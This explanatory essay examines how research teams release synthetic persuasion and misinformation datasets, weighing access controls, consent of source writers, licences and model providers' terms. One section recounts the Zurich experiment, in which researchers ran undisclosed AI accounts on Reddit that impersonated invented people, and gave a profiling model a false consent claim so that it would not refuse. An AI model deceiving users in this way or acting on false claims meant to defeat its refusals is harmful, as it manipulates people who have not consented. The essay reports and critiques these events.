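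The researchers made the notices less dangerous before deciding on access, by using fictional organisations, placeholder identifiers and links that don't work. They then promised to publish the test protocol, scoring rubric and analysis code, but to give the notices only to researchers who ask. The material they promised to publish doesn't include the instructions that produced the notices, which avoids the gap in Jose and colleagues' policy.

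The same study shows why a team should judge each part of a collection separately. Before writing the notices, the researchers generated 10,794 narratives intended as misinformation, of which 8,201 passed another model's screening as credible and likely to be shared. Two people then checked 150 of those that passed. They classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. None of the 10,794 narratives gave the reader a concrete instruction. The team called both the narratives and the notices misinformation, but the narratives would have been of little use to a scammer.

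Even for the notices, an open release might have added little risk. Criminals already have authentic examples to copy, such as the 100 real scam text messages from an existing archive that the team also used to test the assistants. But the restriction hardly hinders other researchers if the team answers requests promptly, since those researchers can still read the protocol and write their own notices.

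### Labels and usage guidelines

Some teams rely on labels to prevent confusion about what a text is. In most datasets the label is stored separately from the text, for example in a column that names the model or the intended category, so anyone who copies only the text loses the label.

Wang and colleagues removed any notice that a story was fictional from the articles in MANYFAKE, so an article reads as a genuine report once someone separates it from the file. Putting a warning inside each text would not solve this problem, because a user could delete it. It would also spoil the research, because a detector could learn to recognise the warning and ignore everything else. Its score would then not measure how well it detects fake news outside the dataset, which carries no such warning.

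Labels don't prevent deliberate misuse, but they are still worth having. They protect people who come across a dataset and don't realise that its contents are false, such as a student looking for news articles or a company assembling training data.

Usage guidelines have a similar limit. The MALINT team strongly encourages ethical use and asks that any system built with the data be transparent and include oversight and safeguards. Jose and colleagues say their dataset is for research and development only. Neither team describes how it would learn of a violation or what it would do about one.

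A guideline may influence a company that wants a good reputation, or remind a student to think about consequences, but it gives a malicious user no reason to stop. So a team shouldn't count a guideline as reducing the risk of deliberate misuse unless the team also controls who receives the data.

### Data on request

Offering data on request lets a team see who wants it, but requests often produce no data. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) contacted researchers who had indicated in 1,792 biomedical papers that they would share their data. Only 14% replied, and about 7% sent the data.

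Requests for synthetic corpora may succeed more often than requests for medical data. Medical researchers often have to protect patients, and preparing their files can take days, whereas a file of machine-written notices is easy to email. But requests can fail for some of the same reasons. Authors change jobs and email addresses and get little credit for answering requests, so a dataset offered on request may become unavailable after a few years.

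The *Beyond Belief* team says it will provide the notices to researchers upon request, and Jose and colleagues say their dataset "can be made available". Neither ethics statement explains who counts as a researcher, how the team would check an applicant's identity, or whether recipients may pass the files on. Depending on how strict a team is, it might turn away an independent researcher with a good reason for asking or send the data to anybody with a plausible story.

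A better offer would name a contact that is likely to last, such as a department or library, and state the conditions and a time limit for a reply. The team could also publish how many requests it received and granted, so that readers could judge whether the data was really available.

### Gated access and replication

Gated access means people must meet certain requirements before they can download a dataset. On Hugging Face, for example, the dataset's owner can require visitors to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions. The owner can approve each person by hand or let the site approve everyone who completes the form.

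Automatic approval records who downloaded the data and doesn't depend on a busy author. It doesn't verify identities, so it mainly deters casual misuse. Manual approval can be stricter, but it brings back the delays of sharing data on request.

How much gated access hinders replication depends on which materials are gated. Reviewers are often anonymous and may not want to identify themselves to a paper's authors to check the data. Researchers who compare many datasets have to apply for each one separately and may leave out those that take too long. If they build a new dataset from a gated one, they have to decide who may see it.

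A team could reduce these drawbacks by restricting access to only the most sensitive texts, but this works less well when those texts produce the main result. In Persuaficial, the obvious candidates are the 16,320 rewrites that make persuasion subtler, since they could show somebody how to avoid detection. But Modzelewski and colleagues' detectors did worst on these rewrites, so other researchers most need to examine them. Restricting access to them would make the paper's most important finding the hardest to check.

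Restricting access is easier to justify for *Beyond Belief* than for Persuaficial. *Beyond Belief* has few notices, they resemble usable scams, and other teams can apply its published protocol to their own notices. Persuaficial's subtle rewrites are numerous and easy to imitate, and they are useful largely because everyone can test detectors on the same set.

### Datasets after withdrawal

Experience with image datasets suggests that withdrawing openly published data when a problem appears has a limited effect. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines nearly 1,000 papers that cite three well-known collections of pictures of people. The creators of two of them, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC, took them down in 2019 after criticism over privacy and surveillance. Researchers continued to use both, and copies and modified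 versions remained available elsewhere.

A text corpus such as Persuaficial is much smaller than those image collections, so people can keep and share copies even more easily.

Withdrawing a dataset can still be worthwhile because it alerts honest researchers to a problem, especially if the team leaves a notice at the original address explaining what was wrong and which version, if any, to use instead. Without a notice, someone who finds a copy may never learn why the original was removed. Withdrawal does not stop a malicious user who has already downloaded the file, so a team deciding whether to publish should not count on it as a safeguard.

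### What conferences and ethics boards check

The Persuaficial team presented its work at a meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which requires authors to complete a checklist on responsible research. Authors state whether they have discussed potential risks, such as malicious use, and answer questions about licences, the intended use of data, personal information and ethics approval. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks more directly about release. Its authors must say whether they describe safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse.

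These checklists make authors consider the subject, but they don't set a standard for an acceptable answer. A team can discuss energy use and annotator bias under the heading of risk and never mention propaganda. It can also decide that its dataset doesn't have a high risk of misuse, and then the question about safeguards doesn't apply. Reviewers may object, but their main task is to judge the research, and they usually have little information about who might misuse a dataset.

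Ethics boards mainly protect the people who take part in a study. The MALINT team obtained ethics board approval for its annotation process, in which paid annotators read disinformation. The *Beyond Belief* team says it warned its annotators that the content might be misleading and paid those who were not authors $15 an hour.

Readers can learn little from an ethics board's approval about whether strangers might misuse the finished dataset. Under the US federal rules on human-subjects research, the risks a board assesses should not include the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A project in which a model writes propaganda and software classifies it may involve no human subjects, so it might never reach a board.

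Language researchers have proposed filling this gap themselves. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, surveyed people in the field about dual use and used the answers to write a definition and a checklist that conferences could add to their existing forms. They define dual use as the intentional, harmful reuse of technology and scientific artefacts, which excludes accidents and biased results. One question on the checklist is whether someone could use the work to manipulate people, for instance by spreading disinformation. The survey predates all seven papers in the table, and researchers' habits may have changed since.

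A direct question like that would have required the Persuaficial team to address hostile reuse in writing. The team could have estimated the cost of regenerating the texts and explained why other researchers need the subtle rewrites, all in a few sentences. Reviewers could then have assessed the argument, and later teams could have reused it or explained why their data was different.

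## Consent and permission for the source texts

Researchers who use a model to rewrite texts usually take them from a dataset that another team collected from a website. The writers, the site, that team and the people who later read the model's output may each have a view about the new use. Permission from one of them doesn't mean that the others agree.

### Four kinds of permission

| Permission from | What it concerns | What the Persuaficial team reports |
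|---|---|---|
| the person who wrote the text | whether a model may rewrite their words, and for what purpose | nothing |
| the platform or publisher | whether researchers may collect and reuse text from its site | nothing |
| the team that built the source dataset | whether others may use its collection and labels | the datasets were public, or the team had explicit permission |
| the people who rate or read the output | whether they agree to read persuasive or false text, or to be its target | only researchers and trained annotators checked the texts |

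Modzelewski and colleagues write in their ethics section that their three source datasets are either publicly available or were "used with explicit permission from their original authors". Since the sentence is about datasets, these authors are almost certainly the researchers who compiled them, rather than the journalists, officials and forum users who wrote the texts. The team doesn't specify which datasets needed permission. For a publicly available dataset, the statement means only that anyone can download it.

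The gap matters most for Reddit users. Someone who argued with a stranger on ChangeMyView a decade ago, probably under a pseudonym, agreed to a public conversation. Persuaficial contains 8,000 machine-written texts based on posts from that forum, with 16 versions of each of 500 persuasive passages. Nothing in the team's statement indicates that the people who wrote the passages knew they were being used this way.

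Journalists write for publication and expect others to quote and criticise their work. The news outlet often controls the right to reuse an article, so the journalist and the dataset's creators may not be able to grant it. Copyright is a separate question from consent. Journalists might also object to how their articles are labelled, since the persuasion techniques in the news dataset include attacks on reputation and manipulative wording.

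Diplomats have the weakest claim to be asked for consent. Their official posts on X are a government's attempt to influence the public, and requiring consent would let governments block research on their own propaganda. X may still set conditions on collecting posts in bulk, but those are between the company and the researchers.

Persuaficial raises few concerns about the people who read its output, because the annotators knew what they were reading and the team did not try to change anyone's mind.

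### How ChangeMyView became a dataset

Chenhao Tan and colleagues at Cornell University collected every ChangeMyView discussion from the forum's creation until August 2015. The main part of the dataset in *Winning Arguments* has 18,363 discussions, with more than 1.1 million posts and replies by 69,965 people. The team set aside another 2,263 discussions for testing. They put the dataset on a public web page.

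The forum's users wrote the text and also labelled it by awarding deltas. Tan and colleagues valued these labels because they came from the participants and applied to individual arguments. Users awarded deltas to acknowledge good arguments and probably did not think they were also labelling data for persuasion research.

The team left out discussions whose original poster had already deleted their account, because it could not attribute those posts to a user. If someone deleted an account or a comment after the collection, their text is still in every downloaded copy. Persuaficial makes withdrawal harder, because a user would have to find up to 16 rewrites that no longer contain their wording.

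Asking almost 70,000 people for consent would have been impractical, but the team could realistically have messaged the writers of 500 passages on Reddit. Many accounts that old are probably inactive, so most messages might have gone unanswered, and the team would have had to decide whether to use texts whose writers didn't reply. It could at least have told the forum's moderators and offered users a way to have their texts removed.

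### Whether rewriting protects privacy

Modzelewski and colleagues argue that their method avoids reproducing identifiable passages because it keeps the meaning of a source text but changes the wording. This protects against someone finding a person by pasting a sentence into a search engine. But the method is designed to keep the facts in the text, and those can also identify a person.

Suppose a forum user argues against closing rural hospitals by explaining that she is a midwife on a particular island and that she lost a child when the ferry was not running. A faithful paraphrase has to keep her job, the island and the death because her argument depends on them. Her neighbours would recognise her in any wording, and a stranger could find the original comment by searching the public ChangeMyView dataset for the same details.

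The team's quality checks make this problem worse. Annotators who checked the one-sentence summaries for the open-ended texts had to reject any that turned a fact about one person into a general statement. In the guidelines' example, a named man fainted after a COVID-19 vaccination, and a summary stating that "people" fainted counts as an error. The rule is sensible for accuracy, but it forbids the change that would have hidden his identity. The annotators who checked the finished texts also had to mark factual omissions as errors.

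Llama 3.3's rewrites had noticeably fewer proper names than the originals when it was told to make the persuasion subtler. This was the only one of the 16 combinations of model and instruction in which names were among the five language features that changed most. The loss of names therefore looks like a side effect of one model's style, and a team could not rely on it to protect the people named.

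The practical risk is probably small for most of the corpus. Many of the names in news articles and diplomats' posts belong to politicians, and many forum arguments are about principles or statistics and include no personal story. The risk is concentrated in the 500 ChangeMyView passages, which one person could read in a few days. Removing any that describe the writer's health, family or experience of crime would have supported the privacy claim much better.

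### Objections that don't depend on privacy

A writer could object that Persuaficial used their work for a purpose they reject, even if nobody could identify them. Someone who argued politely for stricter gun laws may not want a model to make the same argument more manipulative or harder to recognise as persuasion. The instructions for the open-ended texts required persuasion and listed distraction and attacks on reputation among its forms, so a model could add a smear to a position the writer had argued fairly.

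The usual reply is that public argument is open to study. Critics quote, parody and restate their opponents' arguments without asking, and a teacher may rewrite a famous speech to show students how its rhetoric works. If such uses required consent, the people whose persuasion most needs scrutiny could refuse it. Persuaficial is also meant to improve detection, which many forum users would presumably support.

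This reply is convincing for diplomats and slanted news articles. It is weaker for forum users, because the team used their arguments to produce new persuasive texts and released these under an open licence, which lets other people use them for purposes unrelated to research. A team that kept the rewrites to itself, or shared them only with other researchers, could more easily claim to be just studying the forum.

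### What users expect

Surveys suggest that many social media users expect researchers to ask permission before using their posts. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018). Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and a majority thought researchers should not do so without consent. Their answers also depended on who was doing the research, what it was about and how the researchers would present the results.

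In *Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research* (2017), Matthew Williams, Pete Burnap and Luke Sloan reported a survey of 564 Twitter users. About four in five expected researchers to ask before publishing their posts, and about nine in ten wanted to remain anonymous.

Both surveys are old, and neither covered language models. They also concern Twitter, where many people post under their real names. A pseudonymous Reddit user might care less about a researcher reading an old comment, or more about a model imitating it. The surveys are decent evidence that posting in public isn't consent to research, but they can't show how many ChangeMyView users would object to Persuaficial.

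Researchers have often studied public posts without formal ethics review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review of research that used Reddit data, in which only 13.9% of the studies mentioned an institutional review board or a similar term. The article also describes a paper whose authors said they had ethical approval but retracted it after extensive complaints, including from people with experience of its subject. A study of public posts can have ethical approval and still distress the people who wrote them.

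### Reddit's rules

On Reddit, permission from the platform can come from the company, which sets rules for the whole site, and from volunteer moderators, who set further rules that users of each forum must also follow.

Reddit tightened its rules on data after researchers had collected the ChangeMyView dataset. Its 2023 API terms barred developers from training AI models on users' posts without permission from the rights holders. In 2024 it published a public content policy that required a contract for commercial use and directed academic researchers to a separate process. These rules are not evidence of what researchers could properly collect in 2015, but a team starting now would have to take them into account.

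Reddit sells access to its content. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, OpenAI has an agreement to train its models on Reddit posts. Such an agreement gives a developer the platform's permission, but it doesn't mean anyone asked the users.

ChangeMyView's moderators are fairly relaxed about researchers who only read the forum, but object to those who take part in discussions without telling anyone. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they were "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who explain their plans in advance. The moderators have also published a list of studies in which the forum took part. The Persuaficial team would therefore probably have received permission if it had asked.

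### The University of Zurich experiment

In late April 2025, the moderators of ChangeMyView announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had been running AI accounts on the forum for months. In *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) explained that the forum prohibits undisclosed AI-generated comments. The researchers first contacted the moderators in March, after collecting their data, and the moderators said they would have refused permission.

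The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They assigned each new post at random to one of three conditions:

- in the generic condition, models saw only the post;
- in the personalised condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation;
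- in the community-aligned condition, a model further trained on successful ChangeMyView comments wrote the reply.

Another model built a personal profile from the user's last 100 posts and comments. The system then generated 16 possible replies to every post. A language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the winner went online after a random delay of at least 10 minutes, typically about 15.

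Many comments were written in the voice of invented people. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another criticized the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, as 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful, so someone on the team presumably approved each of these.

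The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and said it need not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published the full prompt. The researchers don't appear to have explained the false statement, but they probably included it to keep the model from refusing. A model can't check such a claim, so its cooperation isn't evidence that a study has the consent it needs.

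#### A model trained on winning comments

For the community-aligned condition, the researchers took ChangeMyView comments that had earned deltas before the experiment and used them for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model. They then posted the model's replies to users of the same forum. The people who wrote those comments had unknowingly helped to train a system that other members mistook for a person. The draft doesn't specify whether the comments came from the *Winning Arguments* dataset or from a newer copy of the forum.

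The trained model was less successful than the untrained ones. Its comments received a delta 9% of the time, compared with 17% in the generic condition, 18% in the personalised condition and about 3% for human comments. However, the generic and personalised conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. The moderators criticised this use of several models.

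The percentages also cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers commented on, because they excluded posts that were later deleted. If unpersuaded users were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates would be too high.

According to the draft, no user suspected the accounts of posting AI-generated text. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for violating its terms of service by the time the moderators listed 13 that were still active.

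#### The ethics review

The researchers told the moderators that the university's institutional review board had approved the study, and gave an approval number. The university later described a weaker process, in which its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed, in April 2024, a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. Ho (2025) reported in *The Washington Post* that the project comprised four studies and that only the Reddit experiment used chatbots.

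The faculty's ethics committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that such advice is not legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The team went ahead without telling participants and knowingly broke the forum's rules.

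According to the CMV Mod Team, the committee had considered arguments based on people's values, but the researchers switched to personalised arguments and a fine-tuned model without consulting it again. The committee therefore never assessed the profiling of users, which was among the most intrusive parts of the study.

It is unclear how far the university was responsible. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's position that the lead researcher started the experiment after leaving in September 2024, and that no Zurich staff or students were involved while it ran. The draft nevertheless cites the Zurich committee's approval, and the committee later gave the principal investigator a formal warning. A researcher who changes jobs can apparently keep using an old approval, even if the institution that gave it no longer considers itself responsible.

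#### Whether the researchers could have asked

The researchers said disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". This is true of the exact study they ran, since users who knew they were debating a machine might have responded differently. Research ethics sometimes allows a study to begin without consent for this reason. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out the conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth the loss of consent. Researchers should also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data.

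Hurst adds that researchers who study a community need permission from whoever is responsible for it, as they would from a school's administration before studying its pupils. She thinks the moderators had that role on ChangeMyView, and the researchers did not have their permission. Hurst also believes that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the experiment was no longer low-risk, though she admits that an ethics committee might not have foreseen such impersonation. The members who replied to the accounts learned what had happened from the moderators' announcement, weeks after the researchers had finished.

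The researchers could have studied at least part of the question in other ways. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of ChangeMyView discussions, without experimenting on people who had not agreed. Researchers can also conceal persuasion from people who know they are in a study. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. But the participants knew they were using a chatbot, so the study could not test how people respond to an AI that passes for another forum member. To test that, researchers could have set up their own discussion site, recruited volunteers and told them that some members might be machines.

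Some critics thought the harm went beyond the people who received replies. The research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab asked in Retraction Watch whether users would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work without that trust. This harm is hard to measure and individual consent would not prevent it, which is a good reason to involve the moderators.

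#### Reddit's response and later events

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said it violated Reddit's user agreement and the forum's rules, announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the research team, and said Reddit had banned all the accounts. Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced the outcome of those demands.

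The moderators had asked the university to discourage publication. The committee replied that it had no legal power to prevent publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the study offered important insights at minimal risk. The moderators answered that publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to run similar studies. After the public criticism, the researchers decided not to publish and issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology".

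When the researchers removed public access to the draft, Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had downloaded, so the results remain available although no journal has published them. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling of users. She had not opened a formal investigation at that point, partly because she first had to establish whether the university or individual researchers were responsible.

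The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments. Its written guidance from that September, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), requires researchers who collect data covertly to inform participants immediately afterwards and obtain their written consent to use the data. If they plan to publish anonymised raw data, they must also tell participants and get their agreement to publication. A study like the Reddit experiment could hardly meet these requirements, because many users would never reply.

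The guidance also allows group applications, which the moderators had criticised as open to abuse. One application can cover several studies for up to four years, including some not yet planned in detail. Researchers need to apply again only if a change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", and they must check this themselves. The guidance doesn't mention online communities or platform rules. The committee may deal with them in the checklist or when reviewing a particular study, but researchers who read only the guidance would not learn that they need to consult moderators.

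## What licences and terms of use can control

Modzelewski and colleagues licensed Persuaficial under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 (CC BY 4.0), an open licence. A copyright licence permits others to do things that the copyright owner could otherwise stop. It can therefore control only material in which the licensor holds rights, and those rights may be very limited for machine-written text.

### What CC BY 4.0 permits

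According to Creative Commons' official summary, *Attribution 4.0 International*, the licence lets anyone copy and redistribute the material in any format, and adapt it, for any purpose, including a commercial one. Users must give credit, link to the licence, indicate any changes and avoid suggesting that the licensor endorses them. The licensor can't withdraw these permissions from people who follow the terms.

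The summary has no legal force, because only the full text of a licence is legally operative, according to Creative Commons' *Legal Code Defined*. The full text of CC BY 4.0 doesn't mention manipulation, deception or propaganda either.

A political consultancy could therefore adapt Persuaficial's subtle rewrites for a campaign and sell the result, provided that it credited the dataset. A covert operator posing as an ordinary voter would break the licence, but only by leaving out the credit, because naming the source could expose the account. Permission ends automatically after a breach and returns if the user corrects the breach within 30 days of discovering it. A team that objects to how someone uses its work can ask them to remove its name, which protects the team's reputation but doesn't stop the use.

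The licence also does not cover all of the source writers' rights. Creative Commons warns that privacy, publicity or moral rights may still limit how the material can be used. CC BY does not exempt anyone from data protection law if a rewrite still identifies a Reddit user.

### Stricter and looser alternatives

The main alternatives differ in whether they restrict what the data can be used for. Apache 2.0, a common software licence that some teams also apply to data, has no such restrictions. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) add a list of forbidden uses to an otherwise fairly open licence.

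| Licence | Main conditions | Would it forbid covert propaganda? |
|---|---|---|
| CC BY 4.0 | credit the source and indicate changes | only because the operator omits the credit |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 | the same, and no use aimed mainly at commercial advantage or payment | also if someone does it for profit |
| Apache 2.0 | include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files | only if the operator drops the notices |
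| RAIL | obey the list of forbidden uses and pass it on to later users | yes, if the list covers it |

A non-commercial licence is poorly suited to preventing misuse. A ministry that spreads propaganda through its own staff isn't seeking payment, so it may be complying with the licence, while a company that wants to train and sell a detector probably can't use the data.

RAIL terms come closer to controlling misuse, but their effect depends on their wording. The licence for BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, forbids generating or spreading verifiably false information to harm others. That clause would not cover most of the texts in Persuaficial, because persuasive text need not be false. A team would have to write its own clause, such as one that forbids using the texts to influence people who don't know the texts' origin.

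Normally only the rights holder can enforce these licences, so the readers whom an operator manipulates have no claim under them. The rights holder would have to notice the texts, identify the operator and sue in a country whose courts could reach them. Asking a platform to remove infringing posts is quicker, and may be the most practical use a research team can make of a restrictive licence. An operator who already breaks platforms' rules by running fake accounts is unlikely to worry about a lawsuit or a removal request.

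### Whether machine-written text has copyright

A removal request of this kind depends on a valid copyright, and text that a machine wrote on its own can't be copyrighted in the United States. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in an image and listed his AI system as the sole author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025 because the law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

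Thaler had said that no human contributed to the image, so his case didn't settle how much human input is enough for copyright. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over the output to be its author, though a person can own what they add by editing or arranging it. It also said that if someone feeds their own work into a model and it remains perceptible in the output, their copyright covers that part.

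By this reasoning, the Persuaficial team has little copyright to license, because they used the same four instructions for thousands of texts and published what the models returned. If a paraphrase keeps some of the original's creative expression, the journalist or forum user who wrote the original holds the copyright in that expression. The team can't license it under CC BY, which covers only rights that the licensor has authority to grant.

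In the European Union, copyright protects a work only if it is its author's "own intellectual creation". The EU's Court of Justice has not decided how this test applies to machine output, but national courts have reached results similar to the American ones. In 2023, a Prague court refused protection to an image generated from a prompt, and in February 2026 a Munich court did the same for AI-generated logos. Both were lower courts, and a case with more human editing could turn out differently.

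A collection can be protected even if its contents aren't. American copyright law requires some creativity in selecting or arranging the contents, which is hard to find in a random sample of 500 texts run through every combination of model and instruction. EU law adds a separate right for databases that took a substantial investment to compile, and CC BY 4.0 covers that right too. But the Court of Justice held in 2004, in a case about horse-racing data, that only money spent obtaining, checking or presenting existing data counts, not money spent creating it. The cost of generating Persuaficial's texts therefore probably doesn't count.

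The code, the documentation and any annotators' explanations are easier to protect because people wrote them. The synthetic texts, which carry the risk of misuse, have the weakest protection.

A contract can restrict material that has no copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American appeals court enforced a licence on telephone listings that anyone could otherwise have copied. In 2015, the Court of Justice similarly allowed Ryanair to restrict access to flight data by contract, even if no copyright or database right protected it. This is a legal advantage of gated access, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If one of them leaks the file, the team can pursue that person but usually not strangers who find the copy.

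### What the model providers' terms require

The companies behind the four generating models set their own conditions. Modzelewski and colleagues list the two commercial models only as "Commercial". They used these through Google's and OpenAI's APIs, which let a program send requests to a company's model, and ran Gemma and Llama through DeepInfra, a hosting company.

| Model | Terms on deceptive content | Terms on training with its outputs |
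|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | bar content intended to misinform or mislead | permit it, but a model trained to perform like Gemma inherits Gemma's restrictions |
| Llama 3.3 | bar intentional deception, including disinformation | permit it, but the name of a model that others can use must begin with "Llama" |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | bar misleading activities, with possible exceptions for science | bar customers from developing competing models |
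| GPT-4.1 Mini | bar deceiving others, including through disinformation | bar customers from developing competing models, with an exception for some classifiers |

#### Deceptive content

Most of these rules depend on intent. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* forbids fraud and other deceptive actions. It also forbids several other acts, such as impersonation and falsely claiming that a person wrote the content, when they are done "in order to deceive". It allows for exceptions on educational or scientific grounds. Generating persuasive text to test detectors, and labelling it as synthetic, seems compatible with these terms.

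Meta's definition of "disinformation" is broader. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* includes information presented so as to draw a false conclusion, if it is intended to mislead or actually does so. A text that misleads readers could therefore qualify even if its author didn't intend it to. The Persuaficial project probably misled nobody. If research might fall under a prohibition, Meta invites the researchers to write to it and decides case by case.

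These policies apply to the people who use the models. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for misuse of its products. This monitoring might catch someone who asks Gemini for propaganda, but it can't detect someone who copies Gemini's old answers from a public dataset. A published corpus therefore has a small advantage over a commercial chatbot for a propagandist, although an open-weight model on their own computer offers the same privacy.

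#### Training on the outputs

Google and OpenAI let their customers publish what the models write. Under the *Gemma Terms of Use*, Google claims no rights in Gemma's outputs and doesn't treat the outputs themselves as derivatives of the model. OpenAI assigns whatever rights it has in an output to the customer. These terms therefore don't seem to prevent the team from releasing the texts under CC BY.

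Licences and terms of use can conflict when someone trains a model on a synthetic dataset. CC BY permits adaptation for any purpose, but OpenAI and Google don't let API customers use their services to build competing models. The terms Databricks publishes for the Google models on its platform explicitly forbid using outputs to develop a similar or competing product.

OpenAI makes an exception for models that mainly classify data, provided that the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. Modzelewski and colleagues trained a few simple classifiers to distinguish the GPT-4.1 Mini texts from human writing, a use that fits the exception well. A persuasion detector sold to the public would fall outside it, but OpenAI might not consider such a product a competitor.

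Someone who downloads Persuaficial may not have agreed to any of these terms. Even if they have an OpenAI account, OpenAI's restriction appears to concern the outputs generated for them, not those generated for a Polish research institute. OpenAI could enforce its terms against its customer, but would have a much weaker claim against someone who received the text from that customer under an open licence.

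The terms can also depend on how someone accesses a model. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked what the rules allowed him to build with Gemma 4. Someone replied that Google's API terms applied to him because he was using the company's service rather than running a downloaded copy. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, so if a team repeated the Persuaficial experiment with a downloaded copy, the licence would not restrict what the team used the model for.

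### One comment from Reddit to a trained model

Suppose the team takes a ChangeMyView comment about rent control, has Llama 3.3 rewrite it more subtly and publishes the rewrite in Persuaficial. A start-up then trains a writing assistant on the corpus.

A Reddit commenter owns the copyright in their comment and has given Reddit a licence to use it. Researchers can often copy comments for analysis without permission. Since a 2019 directive, EU law has allowed research organisations to copy material for text and data mining if they have lawful access to it, but this exception doesn't cover publishing a new version. Copyright protects the comment's expression but not its argument, so whether a rewrite needs permission depends on how much of the original wording and structure it keeps, and a close paraphrase is riskier than a text that follows the comment loosely.

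The rest of the corpus comes from other sources. News outlets have more money to defend a copyright than forum users do. Posts that American diplomats write as part of their job have no copyright in the United States, because federal law excludes works of the US government from copyright.

Under Meta's *LLAMA 3.3 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2024), anyone who trains another AI model on Llama's outputs and distributes that model must start its name with "Llama". Meta confirms that the rule covers training on a synthetic dataset. A quarter of Persuaficial, 16,320 texts, comes from Llama, so a developer who accepted Meta's licence and trains on the whole corpus should probably follow the rule.

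The start-up may never have used Llama. The Llama agreement binds people who use or distribute the "Llama Materials", which it defines as the model and its documentation, without mentioning outputs. A company that only downloads Persuaficial has therefore probably not accepted the naming rule. The team can't easily impose the rule either, because CC BY doesn't let people who share the material add legal restrictions.

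Modzelewski and colleagues slightly mislabel the licence of Llama 3.3 as "Meta Llama 3 Community". According to Meta, the original Llama 3 licence restricts using outputs to train other models, while the licences for version 3.1 and later allow it with attribution. A lawyer who relied on the label could wrongly conclude that nobody may train on these texts.

Gemma's terms have a similar gap. Under them, a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma counts as a derivative, and anyone who distributes it has to pass on Google's restrictions. A detector wouldn't count, but the start-up's writing assistant might, and someone who has seen only a CC BY notice would have no reason to check.

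At the last step, the start-up may not even have to credit Persuaficial when it trains on the dataset, because CC BY doesn't apply where the law already permits a use. In June 2025 a federal judge in California found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, although other American cases continue. EU law also permits commercial text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out.

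Restrictions can therefore be lost between one party and the next, even if each party follows the terms that bind it. The writing assistant could end up subject to no conditions from Reddit, Meta or the Persuaficial team.

### DailyPersuasion and Anthropic's dataset

Published information about a dataset's licence can be contradictory. In *Persuading across Diverse Domains*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write DailyPersuasion, a collection of persuasive dialogues covering 13,000 scenarios in 35 domains. On their project page, they promise that everyone who downloads the dataset will have to sign "a strict license", but they also state that it is already open source on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

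*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) uses DailyPersuasion and lists its licence as Apache 2.0, which requires no signature and allows use for any purpose. DailyPersuasion's creators may have changed their minds, or the repository may carry a standard licence that nobody checked against the ethics statement. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so a stricter licence now would not restrict anyone who had already received a copy under the old one.

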